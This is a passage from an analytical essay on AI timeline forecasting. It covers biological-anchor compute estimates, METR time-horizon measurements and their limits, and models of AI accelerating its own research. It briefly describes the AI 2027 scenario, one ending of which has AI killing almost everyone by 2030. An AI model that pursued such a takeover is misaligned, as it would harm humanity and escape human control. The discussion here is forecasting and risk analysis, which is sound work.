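| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
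| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it performs about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, because human inventions tend to be much less efficient than their natural counterparts and because AI needs far more examples than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she assumed the typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm performing 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at a time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

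The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They use the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs in the time a person would take to process the same material, and Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ a second, ten times the brain's speed. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training examples. Experience with smaller networks suggested that α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse.

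Cotra called H, the time a model must spend on each training example before it gets feedback, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning how to master a new profession might have to spend months on each example. Every tenfold increase in H makes training take ten times as much computation. She thought any value of H from a second to several years was plausible.

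Finally, she cut off the low end of each distribution. If 10²³ operations had been enough, some company would already have built a transformative model, because the game-playing system AlphaStar had used that many for only about $1 million. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which is one reason that anchor has so little weight.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra needed three forecasts to turn a computing requirement into a date. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

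A simplified version of the calculation shows where her date comes from. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ operations at the price she assumed. By 2050, computation is a thousand times cheaper, spending has reached its ceiling at about 500 times the 2025 level, and algorithms, which double in efficiency every three years, are about 320 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give the equivalent of about 6 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms, or twice the median for the medium-horizon anchor. At that point, roughly half of the total probability lies below the amount of computation somebody can afford.

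The full model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050. Her estimates varied widely with the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive estimates for 2036 as 2%, 18% and 45%.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Convergence Analysis gives her revised probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She changed her forecast partly because of the price of computing. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used as her reference, large companies paid a half or a third of the rental price, and programs used more of each chip's capacity. Together these meant that a dollar in 2025 would buy nearly ten times as much computation as Cotra had first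 assumed.

Hadshar also ran the model with numbers from the superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament, and the median moved to about 2090. The biggest cause was that their answers implied spending would double only every 8.4 years. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. The 2090 date therefore mostly reflects how badly they underestimated investment.

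### Whether biology says anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on the number of operations in a brain or in the history of life. He argued that these numbers depend on how biology happens to work and don't limit what a different algorithm would need. An engineer in 1900 couldn't have used the energy consumption of birds to predict when the aeroplane would be invented. He expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050.

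In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended the method. He argued that if training a huge model by brute force would work, AI should arrive by the time such training is affordable, and any cleverer method would only bring it sooner. On this view, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect AI before Cotra's date.

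The bound holds only if brute force works. Cotra gave a 10% chance that 2020 methods would fail even with as much computation as evolution used. She thought 25% defensible and could not see how anyone would justify 50%. Her best evidence was that AlphaStar's training had used less computation than all the world's nervous systems perform in a second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. This is persuasive evidence that evolution was wasteful, but playing a computer game is very different from running a company. Many of the AI researchers who told the AAAI survey that scaling was unlikely to yield AGI would presumably give a higher chance of failure, although the survey did not ask about training runs anywhere near as large as evolution's computation.

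So far, events have supported Cotra's method but Yudkowsky's earlier dates. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that no new paradigm had replaced the scaling of neural networks and that progress had remained smooth enough to measure. It also found that Cotra's median forecast was about twenty years too late.

The essay also argues that the anchors mattered less than critics supposed, because the high and low ones nearly offset each other, and keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That is right about the median. The essay is less convincing when it rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. The length of task an AI can complete is different from Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model must wait for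 feedback during training. Models trained mostly to predict the next word can now complete tasks lasting hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer work, which makes the anchors that require less computing power more plausible.

### The input that went wrong

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Even an absurd anchor becomes affordable if prices fall for long enough. Nostalgebraist also briefly questioned her forecast of algorithmic progress, and this criticism turned out to be more important.

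Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly improve their results on something nobody has built. But more easy improvements are left to find at the frontier than on an old task. Progress at the frontier was faster than the AlexNet figures suggested, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

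Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 comparison by John Crox of Cotra's forecasts with measurements by Epoch AI. He found that the physical computation used in the largest training runs was growing 3.6 times a year, and that algorithms were becoming 3 times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times Cotra had forecast. Together, these made effective compute grow about 10.7 times a year, while she had expected 3.6 times. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, and about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms.

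The difference compounds quickly. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches the anchors' medians in about these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
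| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

(The first column runs ahead of Cotra's own dates. Her inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year, and less once spending reaches its ceiling.)

On these figures, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median about two years ago. AI has since become very useful, but it has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. On the same figures, effective compute will pass the short-horizon anchor's median within about a year. Passing a median without transformative AI makes an anchor less credible but does not refute it.

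Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range for that input would have widened the range of dates. With a fixed value, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. The growth figure of 3 times a year is also uncertain, because measured efficiency depends heavily on which task researchers choose and the figure comes from a short period of exceptional investment.

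### From one requirement to gradual automation

Cotra's model has a single threshold above which AI is transformative. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, replaces this threshold with a gradual rise in capability. It keeps the idea of effective compute, in which one operation with 2025 software might equal ten with 2020 software. The report defines AGI as AI that can readily do 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

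The model ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. AGI requires as much as the hardest task. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the work. The important quantity is the gap between the effective compute needed for the easiest 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and the amount needed for all of them. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times as much as the 20% milestone. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes about seven years. If it grows 10.7 times a year, closing the gap takes just under four.

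Astral Codex Ten reported that Davidson's own estimate was about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. His model simulates investment and research on chips and software instead of extending fixed trends, and it includes the effect of partly automated research on further progress. Including that feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, the date became 2030.

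Davidson's forecast has an advantage over Cotra's because its slope implies something that people can check before AGI arrives. If AI can do 20% of cognitive work by value and the remaining 80% then takes fifteen years, the model is wrong about the distance, the speed or both. The distance is the weak point, because nobody has measured how much more computation a surgeon's judgement takes than following a call-centre script, and some abilities might not appear at any scale without new ideas. Davidson's framework assumes that improving and scaling current methods is enough.

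### Whether the growth can continue past 2030

All the early dates depend on growth continuing at close to its present speed. Genewein and colleagues use annual growth rates of 1.5 times for hardware, 2.5 times for spending and 3 times for algorithms.

Money is the clearest limit on the growth of training runs. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra assumed, and the cost grows 2.5 times a year, it reaches about $100 billion in 2030. In 2031 it passes 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion, and two years later a single run would take about 5% of GDP. Investors might pay that if AI were already earning trillions. Otherwise, growth in spending has to slow in the early 2030s.

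Electricity and chips become hard to obtain at about the same time. Even if chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper, spending a hundred times as much on a training run means using about a hundred times as much power. If a run drew 100 megawatts in 2025, its successor in 2030 would draw 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build. Developers also can't keep making runs longer, because the chips and algorithms used in a run that lasts for years are out of date before it ends.

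Data is harder to judge. With Cotra's exponent of 0.8, the number of training examples grows more slowly than computation. Five years of growth at these rates would multiply physical computation by about 740 and the data requirement by about 19. The amount people write doesn't grow that fast, so most of the increase would have to come from AI-generated material or from tasks that a computer can mark. That is much easier in mathematics and programming than in management or medicine.

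Growth at the present rate therefore looks possible until about 2030 and unlikely for long afterwards. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, effective compute would still grow 4.6-fold a year, provided chips and algorithms kept improving as they do now. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. If it fell to Cotra's 1.3 times a year, effective compute would only double each year.

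If the slowdown begins at the end of 2031, effective compute has passed the medium-horizon median by then. It reaches the long-horizon median in about 2036 in the faster case and 2041 in the slower one, and the evolution median in about 2040 and 2050 respectively. In both cases, it passes the medians of five anchors, which together carry 80% of Cotra's weight, before the end of 2046. The chance of transformative AI by then is lower than 80%, because half of each anchor's probability lies above its median and because computation may not be the only thing missing.

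Because growth in computing power is expected to slow, the next five years will probably add more orders of magnitude than any later five. A forecaster who relies on computing power should therefore put the most likely date for AGI around 2030 and lower the yearly chance after that. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, they should expect a considerably longer wait.

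## Extrapolating measured capability

Another way to forecast AI capability is to measure each new model on the same scale, plot the results against release dates and extend the line. Unlike forecasts from base rates or computing budgets, this method starts from what AI systems can already do. Ordinary benchmarks work poorly for this, because models soon score near the maximum and nobody can say how 90% on an easy test compares with 40% on a hard one. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, avoids these problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people to complete.

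### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to tell from four file names which file holds a list of commands. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a program that does it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

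METR found these times by paying skilled people with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, it is a two-hour task. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length. They then ran each AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools) about eight times on each task and recorded every attempt as a success or a failure.

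Agents fail more often as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task and p(t) is the chance of success. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

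A hypothetical agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86 succeeds on 23% of eight-hour tasks and has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. These times describe how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The trend line

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points lay close to a straight line, which means exponential growth:

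H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d).

H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of days since then and d is the doubling time. In the March 2025 result, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The current version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more than twice as many lasting eight hours or longer as the previous version. The doubling time since 2019 was 196.5 days, almost unchanged, though METR had to reuse its old results for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 was 130.8 days, and since 2024 only 88.6. Some of this apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks, because the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. On the new tasks, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower and that of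 GPT-5 was 55% higher, which makes the trend steeper without any change in the models.

METR also found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The formula converts these doubling times into dates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. Going from 16 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long) takes 3.4 doublings. Reaching a work year (2,000 hours, or 125 times as long) takes 7.0.

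| Doubling time | Measured over | One work month | One work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 2019 onwards | Early 2028 | Turn of 2030 |
| 130.8 days | 2023 onwards | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 88.6 days | 2024 onwards | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the middle doubling time, starting from 8.5 hours makes both dates about four months later, and starting from 55 hours makes them nearly eight months earlier. The choice of doubling time affects the work-year date more than the choice of starting point does. Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and expected the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Every date in the table's month column is earlier than that range.

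### Where the measurements ran out

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails. None of its tasks took more than 30 hours, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 that took eight hours or longer. Within weeks of the enlarged task set's release, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated".

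The measurements were already imprecise in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Its corrected horizon was 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this made her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year much too low. But the 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports that Joel Becker of METR told him adding or removing a single task might have moved the result to 8 or 20 hours.

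When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's results. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, which might have been in a model's training data, reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic said it had not trained on them. All of these figures lie within the published interval, which is a reason to quote the interval instead of the 12-hour estimate.

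The slope of the line is more reliable than any point on it. If the tasks are easier for AI than their lengths suggest, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human times to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and guessed lengths. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would affect the slope, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks are longer than their labels, and growth has been faster than the chart shows.

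Multiplying human time by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the successes and failures of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make recent growth look too fast, because the doubling times since 2023 start with GPT-4, at about four minutes. But it can't explain most of the speed, because OpenAI's o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024, was already past the range where difficulty barely rises. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, a doubling about every 100 days. Even if its true horizon was only five hours,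 the doubling time was under five months.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but they are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026, using an updated set of tasks. The set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

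### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a substitute

Because time horizon estimates are uncertain for the most capable models, forecasters have turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI together, much as an examination board compares pupils who sat different papers. A harder benchmark can be added when an old one becomes too easy. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index has no external scale. A model that scores ten points higher is more capable, but nobody can tell directly from the score how much more work it can do.

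A rule of thumb converts points back into hours. Among the models METR had tested, about five points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If ΔE is the difference in points between two models,

H = H0 × 2^(ΔE/5).

Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of just over three hours. By this rule, a model ten points higher would have an 80% horizon of about 12 hours, and one about 29 points higher would reach one work month.

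Benjamin Todd made an estimate of this kind from Anthropic's internal version of the index, putting the most capable available models at 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the 196.5-day doubling time gives 36 hours by late November and the 130.8-day one gives 53, so his estimate fits the slower rate better. This is weak evidence for a slowdown, because 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos Preview. The rule is also based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and forecasters are now applying it to models for which that is no longer possible.

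### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. None involves other people, and few penalize mistakes. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls these tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased, and concludes that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on both. This comparison is less reassuring because none of the tasks was very messy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites the study's figures: the average score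 was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take someone who knows the job one to three hours. METR accepts this and compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do. If the horizon doubles every 130.8 days, agents would close even an 18-fold gap in about a year and a half.

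Since September 2026 there has been better evidence about real work, from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% horizon on this work was therefore no more than about three hours in October, when benchmark estimates were ten times as long. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

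At 80% success the gap is wider. Naam calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from the capabilities index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He adds that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied, and argues that the gap between benchmarks and reality is widening.

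He is more persuasive about the level of capability than about its rate of growth. In October, agents did better on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At success rates of about a quarter to a third, the length of the tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least close to METR's long-run trend. Agents seem to have improved quickly on real work that they still usually fail, but they have been slow to become dependable. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned which ones to give to agents.

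Models seem even weaker at work that depends on judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only just begun to measure this kind of work, so neither result shows a trend.

### Half the time, or nearly always

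Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care in METR's technical report but says the publicity for it dropped the qualifications. It objects to the choice of a 50% success rate, and few employers would keep a programmer who failed at half of his assignments. It also objects to treating the time a person needs as a measure of difficulty, and to extending a result about software to thinking in general.

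METR chose a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest point to measure, and its main defence of the choice is that the trend hardly depends on it. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 for the 50% horizons. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, if this trend holds, AI will succeed 80% of the time at tasks it now completes half the time after about 14 months. That is two doublings, which would take just under nine months at the faster rate since 2023.

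Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. With the invented agent's β of 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 1/209 of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than five minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take 7.7 doublings, which is just under three years at 130.8 days per doubling and about four at 196.5. The wait could be much longer, because agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve describes these failures badly. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend but has not measured them, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

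The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it reliably completes can depend on it for those. One success in ten attempts may be enough when answers are easy to check, as with a computer-checked proof, but 50% is too low to be useful when a mistake can't be undone.

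### Software and other fields

Current training methods suit programming unusually well because a computer can check whether a program works. Developers can therefore have a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever succeeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, but noted that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where the same kind of checking is possible. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

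METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's but grows equally fast is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of 2.4 to 3.6 years, which is short in a twenty-year forecast.

The delay is short only if the doubling times are similar. Second Thoughts compares fields of work to manufactured goods, which all get cheaper with experience but at different rates. Solar panels, for example, have fallen in price faster than wind turbines. A field whose horizon doubles every two years falls further behind software each year. The definition of AGI covers nearly all cognitive work, so the slowest important field determines when it arrives. How long tasks take people is also a poor guide to which field will be slowest.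 Ord observes that AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people find easy and quickly completes other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

### The shape of the curve

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not try fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Until growth starts to slow, tiny differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling of such a curve almost anywhere.

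Some forecasters, including the *AI 2027* team, expect growth faster than exponential. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d,

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. From April 2026, that is November 2029 if the first doubling takes 130.8 days and August 2031 if it takes 196.5. If each doubling instead takes 10% *more* time, starting from 130.8 days, the horizon reaches a work year in August 2029, ten months later than on a plain exponential, and never becomes infinite.

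The doubling time is 196.5 days over the whole period but 88.6 days since 2024. An accelerating curve would produce this drop, but so would a single jump to a faster rate. The obvious candidate for such a jump is the large-scale training of models to reason through problems, which companies began in 2024. If that method's easy gains run out, the rate could fall back. AI's own contribution to research works against such a slowdown. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests was running about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

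The case for an accelerating curve rests partly on an argument about human ability. The argument is that people can carry a project through for years, so an AI that matches them must be able to handle a task of any length. Since an exponential never reaches infinity, the curve would have to bend upwards at some point before AGI. But people have finite horizons on this test too. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the skilled testers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer. And according to Second Thoughts, most jobs don't require planning more than a month ahead, so a finite horizon might be enough.

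The relevant finite horizon is harder to identify. METR counts something as a long task only if nobody could easily divide it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A company can split a year-long project into week-long pieces, but somebody still has to choose the pieces and change the plan as results come in, and that planning is the year-long task. AI with a one-month horizon might do nearly all the pieces and leave the planning to people.

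The twenty-year claim depends less on the exact threshold than on whether the growth continues. If AGI needs a horizon of a full work year, that is 125 times the 16-hour horizon of April 2026. A further factor of 5 allows for 80% reliability, 18 for the speed of people who know the job, and 100 for a field that lags behind software. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 1.1 million, or 20 doublings. At the slower rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, that would take just under 11 years, until early 2037.

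But that calculation runs well past 2030, when growth in computing power will probably slow. If the doubling time tripled at the start of 2031, the target would not be reached until 2049, three years after the twenty-year window ends.

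## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

People did nearly all the research behind the trends in the last two sections, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress will be faster than those trends suggest. This loop could also make up for the slower growth in computing power that is likely after 2030. I. J. Good described the loop in the 1960s, and forecasters have since quantified it. In November 2026, they got measurements from inside a leading company.

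### When the loop runs away

Suppose a company hands all its AI research to AI. The AI finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies of it, and the additional copies help find the next improvements. This needs no new factories at first, so people who expect an intelligence explosion usually expect it to begin in software.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let E be all the research effort so far, and let A be the software's efficiency, here the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. A simple way to connect them is

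A = E^r,

where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Growth runs away only if this number is below 1, which means that r must be above 1: each doubling of research effort must more than double efficiency. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

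| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | Endless doublings within 29 months |

The doublings can't continue forever in practice, because any task must need some minimum amount of computation. As software approaches that limit, r falls below 1 and the explosion ends. The explosion could improve AI greatly before then, or it could end after two or three doublings.

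The exponent r accounts for diminishing returns to research, but the table leaves out researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so that doubling only the researchers multiplies effort by √2. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5 that is 1.12, so progress slows, whereas it would accelerate without the computing limit, and r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. More chips would ease this limit, as would algorithms that let experiments use less computing power and better judgement about which experiments to run.

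Nobody has a reliable value for r. By Epoch AI's measurements, discussed earlier, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which is 1.58 doublings. If total research effort also doubles once a year, r is 1.58. If effort grows fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, r is 0.68. The estimate depends on how people count effort, because a leading laboratory's experiments have grown much faster than its staff. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a formal model of the loop in July 2026, but a reliable estimate of r would also require better data on what goes into research.

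### *AI 2027*

In a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research, and each model helps to build a better one. One of them, Agent-1, is trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. By the end of 2027, AI is superintelligent.

They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a good record with this kind of forecast. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step.

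The published version has two endings, one in which people slow down and another in which, as Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast summarises it, AI has killed almost everyone by 2030.

A detailed story is easy to criticise because any detail could be wrong, and it is easy to mistake for a more confident forecast than it is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. *AI 2027* described one path among many, set in the year its creators thought most likely. Their probabilities for the dates came from separate models.

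### From a story to a model

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has since built the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and human research staff, the share of coding that AI can do, and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run. In each simulated period, human programmers and AI agents supply coding labour, researchers use that labour and the available computing power to run experiments, and the results make software more efficient. This makes AI more capable, so it does more of the work in the next period. Thousands of runs with different inputs give a range of dates.

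The dates are for a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI good enough that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world, if those people had to work without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to many definitions of AGI, and much stricter than some.
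- **Superintelligence.**

The first version used METR's time horizons to decide how capable an Automated Coder had to be. This was its weakest part, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to do to replace every programmer.

In August 2026 the group added two alternatives, based on revenue and uplift. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecasters could guess what a company with an Automated Coder would earn and work backwards to an ECI score. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of the people who use it.

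### Extrapolating uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift *minus 1*, the part that AI adds. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide and d the doubling time,

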